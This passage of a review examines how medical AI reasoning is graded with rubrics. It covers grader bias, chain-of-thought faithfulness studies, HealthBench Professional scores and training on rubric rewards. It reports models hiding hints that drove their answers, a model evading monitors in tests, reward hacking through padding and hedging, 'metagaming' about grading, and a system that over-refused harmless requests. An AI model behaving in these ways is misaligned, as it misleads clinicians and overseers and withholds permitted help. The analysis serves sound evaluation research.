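over-scoring = % of criteria the grader marks as met − % the experts mark as met

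bias index = highest over-scoring − lowest over-scoring

They subtracted the bias index from macro F1, here out of 100, to get an overall score for each grader:

| Grader | Over-scoring of o3 | Of R1 | Of Grok 4 | Bias index | Macro F1 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 | 67.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | −28.5 | −26.5 | −30.0 | 3.5 | 59.3 | 55.8 |
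| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

The bias index measures unequal treatment, whatever its cause. For example, GPT-4.1-nano was much too strict with o3, though both come from OpenAI. Nemotron Nano was far too strict with every model it graded, but this barely affects the index, so the index is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

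Wang and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which cost $0.70 for a full round of grading compared with $41.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They set it to reason at length only about physics, chemistry and style, where this had helped. They chose these settings using the same verdicts that produced the score of 78.2, so it may do slightly worse on new tasks. The index covers only three models, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the grader would treat a later OpenAI model equally.

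PRBench's grader, o4-mini, and its highest-scoring models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, all come from OpenAI. Akyürek and colleagues pooled the marks for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they compared o4-mini with the experts, so their agreement figures can't show whether o4-mini favoured GPT-5.

### Is matching the experts enough?

Researchers often treat a grader as good enough once it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with each other. PRBench's grader meets this standard when agreement is measured by κ. MedHELM's panel of models also meets it. Ismail and colleagues note that the panel's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

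The more the experts agree with each other, the higher the standard for a grader. In ProfBench, experts who marked the same 1,127 pairs of responses and criteria agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.912). The highest macro F1 of any grader was 0.792. If a grader and the experts mark "met" about equally often, macro F1 equals (1 + κ) / 2, so 0.792 corresponds to a κ of about 0.58, close to GPT-4.1's 0.605 in PRBench. Graders with similar agreement therefore look as good as an expert on PRBench and far worse than one on ProfBench, mainly because PRBench's experts disagreed more.

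A grader's measured agreement with experts depends on which expert judgments it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Matching the experts' level of agreement also doesn't mean erring on the same cases. Suppose two experts mark 100 criteria and disagree on 20, so their raw agreement is 80%. A grader also agrees with each of them 80% of the time, on average:

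| Experts' verdicts | Grader's verdict | Number of criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different | Matches one expert | 20 |
| The same | Matches both | 70 |
| The same | Contradicts both | 10 |

The grader can match only one of the two experts on each of the 20 criteria they dispute. These criteria therefore account for an average of 10 disagreements with each expert, regardless of how often the grader matches one or the other. To reach an average of 20, the grader must also contradict both experts on 10 criteria where they agree.

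The 80% agreement figure doesn't reflect how serious the disagreements are. A third expert with the same figure would also contradict both colleagues on 10 criteria, but probably borderline ones, such as whether a passing remark counts as an explanation. The grader's 10 could include saying that a response recommended an urgent chest scan when it didn't. If that criterion is worth 10 points, or failing it caps the score, that one wrong verdict could make a dangerous response look good.

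A more informative test would give the grader responses containing dangerous errors that several experts had agreed on, and count how many it missed. The test would need many such errors, because a grader that caught all of 100 could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Reporting the misses separately for each developer's models would also show whether the grader was more likely to miss dangerous errors in responses from its own developer's models.

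## Whether the written reasoning is the reasoning the model used

Even a grader who never made a mistake would be judging only the written reasoning. Faithfulness is whether the stated reasons match the process that produced the answer, which is a separate question from whether those reasons are good.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

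They argue that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful either. Suppose a system highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

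An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so researchers can nearly always find a case where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured in degrees, separately for particular tasks and inputs. For example, a model's explanations might be faithful enough to rely on for blood tests but not for prescriptions.

Rubrics for trainees mostly avoid this question by assuming that trainees are sincere. ART's marks for metacognition make sense only if trainees are honest about their doubts. Jiang and colleagues say the early studies of IDEA had already cast doubt on this assumption, but those studies mainly found modest agreement between graders, which is weak evidence about sincerity. The surgeons who left out most of their decisions when teaching an operation are a better example, since they were presumably sincere and still gave an incomplete account.

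### Cues that explanations leave out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with cues that the models' explanations never mentioned. One cue was putting the correct option in the same position in every worked example. If a model then picks that position and explains its choice only by the question's content, the explanation omits something that decided the answer.

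*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer stops changing after the second of six sentences, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the other four. The paper notes that such reasoning can still be faithful, much as people can give their real reasons for a decision they have already made.

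Planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the problem in ordinary questions. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, ten times each. In one pair, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. But it also answered "no" to the second, wrongly, in 126 of 200. One of those answers relied on the claim that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

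A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

The lowest rates don't mean that nearly all of a model's explanations are faithful, because a model that knows where both places are will answer both questions correctly even if its explanation is unfaithful. Some of the contradictions may not be rationalisation, since a different wording can lead a model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues consider rationalisation more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

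### Redacting the evidence

Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study of this kind, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026). It tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and, for each step, quoted the phrase in the question that supported it. The researchers then replaced one quoted phrase at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. This removed the evidence for a step, although people often describe the experiment as removing the step itself.

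Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the stated steps did not determine the answers.

One of their examples suggests another explanation. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. Even with both phrases removed, the hair and blood cells would point to the same disease. A good doctor who had used the infections as evidence would probably give the same answer after the redaction. The test can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one whose evidence appears elsewhere in the question.

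The paper also concludes that redaction improved answers more often than it harmed them. That comes from comparing two percentages with very different bases:

| Model | Correct before redaction | Redactions that spoiled a correct answer | Redactions that corrected a wrong answer | Correct after redaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 5% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 11% | 14% | 78% |
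| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 9% | 22% | 84% |

ChatGPT-5 started with 92 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Redaction spoiled 5% of the correct answers (about 4.6) and corrected 31% of the wrong ones (about 2.5). It spoiled more answers than it corrected for all three models, as the last column shows.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. The researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer, then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the hint.

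| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 0% |

Comparing each model's answers with and without the hint shows that the hint clearly changed the answer in most cases. ChatGPT and Gemini gave medical reasons for the hinted option as if there had been no hint. Claude was more open about the hint, but followed it about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. The explanations were only two to four sentences long, and an automatic word search may have missed subtle mentions, but neither seems likely to explain a mention rate of zero.

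A cue like Turpin's, however, had little effect on the models. When the correct answer to every worked example was option B, they wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. All these results come from multiple-choice questions and three closed models that newer ones have since replaced, so they may not apply to a free-text differential diagnosis from a current model.

### Larger medical tests

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 questions, then removed each concept from the question. This changed the answer 23% of the time overall, 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. They interpret this difference as a sign that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts.

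Part of the difference may come from models answering inconsistently. OpenBioLLM-8B changed its answer after 28% of the removals. But when it answered the same unedited question ten times, about 27% of its answers differed from its most common one, so the removals may have had almost no effect. MedGemma changed its answer after 23% of removals, compared with about 4% when the question was unedited, so the concepts it cited evidently did affect its answers. Models answer less consistently on questions they get wrong, which would raise the 40% figure even if their explanations were no more faithful.

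Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited both the questions and the reasoning. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 73% of edits to age, sex, severity or negation in the questions changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

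Two physicians checked a sample of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually fine. The reasoning's failure to mention the new fact is more suspicious, but that can also be reasonable if, for example, the patient's new age makes no difference.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. Deleting or altering reasoning steps left accuracy almost unchanged, although the models still had the question and could have solved it again. In nine of the 11 models, step-by-step reasoning typically did not improve accuracy over answering directly. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not drive the answer. They note that this is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, because a text can correctly describe the real reasons for an answer without having influenced it. The models had at most 14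 billion parameters, and larger models that need long reasoning to solve a problem may behave differently.

Outside medicine, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from the material given to a small forecasting model. In 460 cases, the removal moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. The written reasoning showed no change in 107 of them, or 23%. Unless the forecast moved by chance, the evidence seems to have mattered in those cases without showing up in the explanation. Redundant evidence can't explain this result, because removing it wouldn't have moved the forecast.

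### Explanations that predict behaviour

Most of these experiments look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured how much an explanation reveals about what a model will do next. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

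gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

The gain was between 11% and 37% for all 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model that wrote them, as well as general knowledge about heart disease.

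Some explanations were still badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. But when the men and women were swapped, it swerved, which again killed the men.

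These results fit the view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. The explanations were informative on average, but a reader can't tell from the text which ones are misleading. The cases were short profiles with two possible answers, much simpler than a hospital record.

### What evaluators can see

For many models, evaluators can't read the full reasoning trace. OpenAI has shown users only summaries since it released o1, and Anthropic and Google later adopted redacted or rewritten reasoning, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Open models usually provide the whole trace. Developers have reasons to withhold traces, since competitors could train their own models on them, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the final response leaves out.

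A comparison that mixes traces and summaries can mislead, as with Gemini's low scores on *MoReBench*. A summary can also make a model's reasoning look better than it was by clarifying a confused step. Restricting the comparison to full traces, as OncoRounds did, excludes many of the strongest models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* switched reasoning off in the open models to match the closed ones, so it tested them without a feature they normally use. Even then, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes wrote what looked like a raw trace in its ordinary output.

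The fairest way to apply a rubric is probably to ask every model for an explanation in its final response and mark only that. But asking for an explanation can change a model's answer, as it did for Gemma-3-27B on the Spanish exam, and the explanation may differ from the model's hidden reasoning trace.

Traces may also be becoming less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what developers report about their newest models. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning, and said the model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic's audits still find some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models.

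OpenAI says its findings about Astra evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, so they are not evidence that Astra's medical explanations are unfaithful. But a model that can solve a case without writing out its reasoning may not depend on the reasoning it writes. Outsiders can't check this without the raw traces, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

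### Why a rubric can't settle the question

Suppose two models write the same text, saying that a woman with breathlessness probably has a clot in her lungs because her left calf is swollen. The first model's diagnosis depends on the calf, but the second's depends on her recent knee operation, which the text doesn't mention. Any rubric that scores only the text must give both models the same mark. The text can sometimes be evidence that the written reasoning is unfaithful, such as when a trace argues for one diagnosis and the response gives another, but it can't establish that the reasoning is faithful. Jiang and colleagues therefore want a separate experiment that changes the evidence or the reasoning and observes the effect on the answer.

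For the two models, the experiment might give these invented results:

| Version of the case | First model's probability of a clot | Second model's probability of a clot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Original, asked again | 79% | 81% |
| Calf is normal | 55% | 79% |
| No knee operation | 76% | 50% |

The calf explanation fits the first model but not the second. Repeating the original question shows how much the answers vary by chance. Asking for a probability helps with the problem in the redaction study, because removing one of several clues can lower the probability without changing the diagnosis. *MamaBench* also changes facts in pairs of cases, but it checks whether the new diagnosis is correct, not whether the answer changed in the way the explanation implied.

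Davies and Bearman describe three kinds of unfaithful reasoning, each of which needs a different test. A model may invent reasons for an answer it has already settled on, which researchers can expose by planting cues. It may need to produce the text to reach its answer even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether performance drops. Or the model may hide information in its exact wording, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning should make the answers worse. OpenAI reports no evidence of such hidden messages in Astra's reasoning.

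Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that tests based on editing the input suit language models. Removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may rely on what it learned in training and ignore the case. Repeating each version of a case in several wordings would reduce the first problem but require many responses. Four versions in five wordings, with ten attempts at each, would require 200. Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the model used the reasoning it wrote, because the calf might affect the model's answer for some other reason.

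### Reasons to score the text anyway

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a judge can assess a defence lawyer's case for dismissing a charge without knowing what the lawyer privately believes. A doctor can check MedGemma's false claim about fibrosis and clubbing in the same way, and that claim could mislead a trainee even if it didn't influence the model's answer.

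This is a good defence of scoring expressed reasoning, as long as readers can check what matters. They can't check an influence that the text leaves out, such as the hint in the study by Afolabi and colleagues. According to research that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite, people also often find explanations persuasive when the answer is wrong, so an explanation may discourage the checking that would make it useful.

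They also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong for a claim that a doctor can look up or confirm by examining the patient. It is more convincing for a statement like "I considered her kidney function when choosing the dose". A doctor can check the dose, but only an experiment can show whether the model would have chosen a different one if her kidneys had been failing.

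## What a high score says about practice, and what training on rubrics does to it

When OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, a version of ChatGPT scored 59.0 out of 100 on rubrics that physicians had written. Other physicians, who had unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7. The gap could mean that the model reasons better than those physicians do, or that the rubrics reward things physicians don't usually write down.

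### Physicians marked by physicians' criteria

HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations in which a clinician asks a model for help with a consultation, a document or medical research. OpenAI chose them from 15,079, and at least three physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric. About a third of the conversations come from doctors who were deliberately looking for models' weaknesses, and the hardest ones are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores from the launch:

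| Who wrote the responses | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The product with the 15-point lead combines GPT-5.4 with a search tool for medical literature. GPT-5.4 alone was 4.4 points ahead of the physicians, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with them.

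The choice of hard cases probably doesn't explain the physicians' low score, since cases that expose models' weaknesses should lower models' scores more than physicians'. But selecting hard cases may also bring in more unfair rubrics, and a physician who preferred a different treatment from the one in the rubric would lose points on those too.

OpenAI also reported that doctors tried the same product before launch in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The two figures are compatible because a response can be safe and accurate while omitting half of what a rubric asks for, and everyday questions are easier than ones chosen for difficulty.

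### Scores since April

In May, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) reported in *MDIA* that a system built by their company, TietAI, scored 62.7. The system passes each case through a series of Gemini models that search medical sources, choose a specialist prompt, write the response and check it. They treat its 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians as suggestive because the sampling error is about 2.3 points. The scoring formula they give also omits the length correction in the benchmark's own procedure.

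Cruz and Rey-Blanco's experiments show how much a score can depend on the test software. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician sends a follow-up message, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. The usual software gives the model only the last message. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco supplied the whole conversation, the score rose from 61.0 to 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, and from 52.2 to 58.5 with GPT-5. Nearly all of the gain came from those 115 cases, so the average score on them must have risen by more than 20 points without any change to the system.

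The choice of grader mattered just as much. When the system had the full conversation, the scores given by Gemini and GPT-5 differed by 7.5 points. Even a developer can misconfigure a test. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores about three weeks after publishing them, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Independent researchers ran HealthBench Professional again for *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares 22 models on five medical benchmarks. They ran every case eight times and sorted the results by the kind of expertise required. The table shows four of the ten models with the highest overall scores in the project, and the median for all ten:

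| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decision-making | Safety and ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 |
| Median of ten models | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 |

Astra's lowest score in any category of expertise, 56.3 for medical calculation, was well above the physicians' overall score of 43.7 in April. All ten models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions, and better at assessment and diagnosis (median 59.1) than at planning and carrying out treatment (53.0).

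### Why the physicians scored lower

The simplest explanation is that the models gave better advice. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison that supports this. Physicians wrote responses to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 responses from people and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it considered, including accuracy. It also found that the model less often missed a warning sign or failed to ask for necessary context.

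Those reviewers were judging broad qualities, so a quirk in one case's rubric can't explain their verdict. But they too saw only the text, so if a physician had considered a warning sign and dismissed it without comment, the reviewers could have counted it as missed. OpenAI also ran both comparisons and had a commercial interest in the results.

A second explanation is that the rubrics reward thoroughness. Physicians are used to writing briefly and may do so even with unlimited time. Ismail and colleagues argue that rubric-based tests of conversation tend to reward completeness and communication more than they penalise missing one decisive inference. The high communication scores in *InclusionMed* fit this view, although the communication criteria may just be easier. Physicians' scores for each category would help test this explanation. If they trailed mainly on communication and matched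 the models on clinical decisions, the 15-point gap would be weak evidence of a difference in reasoning.

Length alone is unlikely to fully explain a model's high scores. Yong and Chua (2024), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, had 188 people rate replies to complaints sent to a hospital. The staff's replies averaged 76 words and GPT-4's averaged 238. People rated longer staff replies higher, but they rated GPT-4's replies highly regardless of length. This is only indirect evidence, because replying politely to a complaint requires little clinical reasoning.

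The physicians may also have left out what they considered obvious. In HealthBench Professional, the person asking is a clinician, who doesn't need a reminder to check for allergies. Unlike in the second explanation, the missing point may be essential, but the writer assumes the reader knows it. The surgeons who omitted most of their decisions when teaching an operation show how easily this happens.

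Three tests could help to tell these explanations apart:

| Test | If the model reasons better | If the rubric rewards optional detail | If physicians left the obvious unsaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the physicians about each point they omitted | They often get it wrong | They know it but consider it optional | They know it and took it for granted |
| Mark only the critical criteria | The gap remains | The gap shrinks | The gap may remain |
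| Have other specialists decide what to do using each response | They decide better with the model's | No difference | No difference |

The last test should also include junior doctors. They might do worse with the physicians' responses because they can't fill in what a specialist leaves out. If so, the model's thoroughness would be useful in practice.

Scoring completeness and accuracy separately would also help. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, does this for questions about long patient records. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads on completeness, with 64.8%, while GPT-6.2 Sol leads on accuracy, with 98.9%. A physician who wrote short, correct answers would score badly on completeness and well on accuracy.

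### From a good response to a better outcome

A doctor who uses a model also needs it to find the right record, enter the right order and document the decision. *InclusionMed* tests some of this work as "agency", which means taking actions or producing finished documents. GPT-6 Astra scored highest for reasoning, at 58.7, but scored 36.1 for agency, ten points behind Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth for reasoning and twentieth for agency.

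Across all 22 models, the published reasoning and agency scores have a rank correlation of about 0.65. A model that reasons well is therefore more likely to carry out tasks well, but there are large exceptions. The reasoning score is half HealthBench Professional and half diagnostic cases, so the correlation for HealthBench Professional alone could be higher or lower.

PhysicianBench, one of the agency tests, gives a model 100 cases to handle in a simulated record system, with several checks to pass in each case. Among the ten leading models, mistakes in clinical reasoning caused just over half of the failed checks, partly because there were more checks on reasoning than on anything else. But checks on carrying out actions had the highest failure rate, with a median of 17.4%. A written response to the same case could get full marks for recommending the right drug without showing whether the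 model could order it.

Rankings change again with a different mix of tasks. Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 in every specialty and every kind of expertise on HealthBench Professional, but Opus led Astra by 61 to 52 on Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*. That index doesn't include HealthBench, and half of its weight is on factual health knowledge and long office-type tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads it with 65.

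The meaning of a high score also depends on where the patients live. *InclusionMed* could identify a country or region for 338 of the tasks in its five benchmarks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do in a clinic in Kenya, where the available drugs and the common diseases are different. Also, none of the benchmarks was mainly about helping patients or the public.

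None of these comparisons tracked whether patients recovered, so they don't test whether rubric scores are linked to outcomes. Cruz and Rey-Blanco say that benchmark results can't replace clinical trials or studies of real outcomes, and *InclusionMed* also calls for a separate assessment of clinical benefit. OpenAI came closer to practice by monitoring real conversations, and found that the share of health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. But that figure still comes from judging text, and a patient may ignore or misunderstand a correct response.

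Testing whether the rubric is a good guide to which models help patients requires a trial of several models with different scores. A trial of one model would show only whether that model helps. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to a model that scores 45, a model that scores 60 or no model, then compare missed diagnoses and unplanned hospital admissions. The trial would have to be large. If the better model reduced serious errors from 2% of patients to 1.5%, researchers would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole clinics would raise that number, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

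### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers can also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Identifying the better attempts is straightforward in mathematics, where software can check the answer. Software can't check medical advice in the same way, so an automated grader can score it against a rubric instead.

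Take the rubric for the woman with a suspected clot in her lungs, in which an urgent scan is worth 10 of the 20 available points, citing her swollen calf is worth 5, and recommending a clot-dissolving drug immediately costs 8. In one common method, the model writes several responses to the case, the grader marks each criterion, and software adds up the points. The software then compares each score with the group's average, here 0.46:

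| Response | Score | Difference from average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends the scan and cites the calf | 0.75 | +0.29 |
| Recommends the scan and nothing else | 0.50 | +0.04 |
| Meets every positive criterion except the scan | 0.50 | +0.04 |
| Recommends the scan and the clot-dissolving drug | 0.10 | −0.36 |

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. It then repeats this on thousands of other cases. From this group, the model would learn mostly to cite the calf and avoid the drug. It would also learn, very slightly, to omit the scan, because the response without it scored above average. Capping the score of any response that omits the scan would correct this.

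Gunjal and colleagues (2025) used weighted rubrics in this way and called the method Rubrics as Rewards. Ismail and colleagues report that it produced a substantial relative improvement on HealthBench over training with overall ratings on a scale. This is evidence that separate criteria give a model more useful feedback than a single rating. But HealthBench also uses weighted criteria, so the test resembled the training, and part of the gain could come from learning what tends to score well on rubrics.

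Ismail and colleagues suggest another use for rubrics in training. When one model's response meets a critical criterion and another's fails it, the pair can be used to train a model to prefer the better response. They expect detailed expert rubrics to be harder to exploit than a general model of people's preferences, because each criterion refers to specific medical content, but they didn't train a model to test this.

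### Higher scores without better reasoning

A flaw in a rubric gives some responses the wrong score during evaluation. Training on the rubric also teaches the model to produce whatever the flaw rewards. For example, a model trained on the criterion that rewarded a false claim about limewater would learn to repeat the claim.

Listing everything is probably the easiest way to gain points. A response to the clot case that mentions every possible test, cause and risk factor would score 1.00, above all four responses in the table. Longer responses tend to meet more of the positive criteria, so training on a rubric made up mostly of these criteria rewards a model for adding more content.

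Adding content is the wrong habit when the right decision is to do less, such as not attempting resuscitation in the ruptured aneurysm case. Ismail and colleagues point out that tests that reward completeness don't naturally capture such restraint.

A model can also raise its score by hedging. Suppose the physicians who wrote the clot rubric disagreed about giving an anticoagulant before the scan, so they included one criterion for recommending it and another for warning about bleeding after surgery. "Consider an anticoagulant, bearing in mind the risk of bleeding" might satisfy both, but a doctor who reads it still doesn't know whether to give the drug. A response that firmly advises waiting because of the bleeding risk would earn only the second.

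The grader is another weak point. If it accepts a passing mention as an explanation, the model can earn the credit without explaining anything. In *CLExEval*, GPT-4o-mini graded differential reasoning so leniently that training with a similar grader would reward good and bad reasoning almost equally. Some models also reason explicitly about how they will be graded, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

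Scores can rise in a similar way without any training. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that 94% of the positive points an early version of MDIA missed on HealthBench Professional involved specialist knowledge. They added specialist prompts for digestive diseases, eye diseases and neurology, where there was most to gain, then reported a score of 62.7 on all 525 cases. Much of the added knowledge would also help with new patients, such as a warning against the diarrhoea drug loperamide when the patient has a fever. But the developers chose what to add by looking at the test, so the score probably overstates how well MDIA would do on cases they hadn't seen.

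### Checks on a trained model

Penalties can reduce the score a response gains from padding. If the clot rubric subtracted 5 points for tests that wouldn't affect the woman's treatment, the response that listed everything would fall from 1.00 to 0.75, the same score as the one that recommends the scan and cites the calf. The diagnostic cases in *InclusionMed* have a stricter rule. A response counts as correct only if it gives the right main diagnosis and makes no unsupported diagnostic claims, so a model can't improve its score by guessing more.

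Penalties can also make a model too cautious. Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave MDIA a check for dangerous combinations of drugs and conditions. At first, the check applied only when MDIA was writing a document such as a patient leaflet. When they extended it to every task, MDIA's score on a sample of 50 cases fell by 13.8 points because it began refusing harmless educational requests that mentioned a drug. This was a change to MDIA's instructions, but training on a badly written negative criterion could teach a model the same behaviour.

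The most informative check is to score the model on new cases, using a different grader and rubrics written by experts who had no part in the training. Rezaei and colleagues did part of this by testing their trained model on unseen expert rubrics, and their method's lead over its closest rival almost disappeared.

An invented example shows how to read the results of a fuller check:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
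| --- | --- | --- |
| Training rubrics, training grader | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| New rubrics, training grader | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| New rubrics, marked by physicians | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Responses with a dangerous error, according to physicians | 4% | 5% |

The score rose by 0.30 on the training rubrics but by only 0.18 on new ones, which suggests that the model partly learned what the original authors liked. When physicians scored the responses on the same new rubrics, the improvement was only 0.08, so the model had also learned to write responses that the grader overrated. Despite the higher scores, the share of responses with dangerous errors rose from 4% to 5%, though with 1,000 responses in each group this could easily be chance. The physicians would need to mark several thousand more to tell whether the training had made the model less safe.
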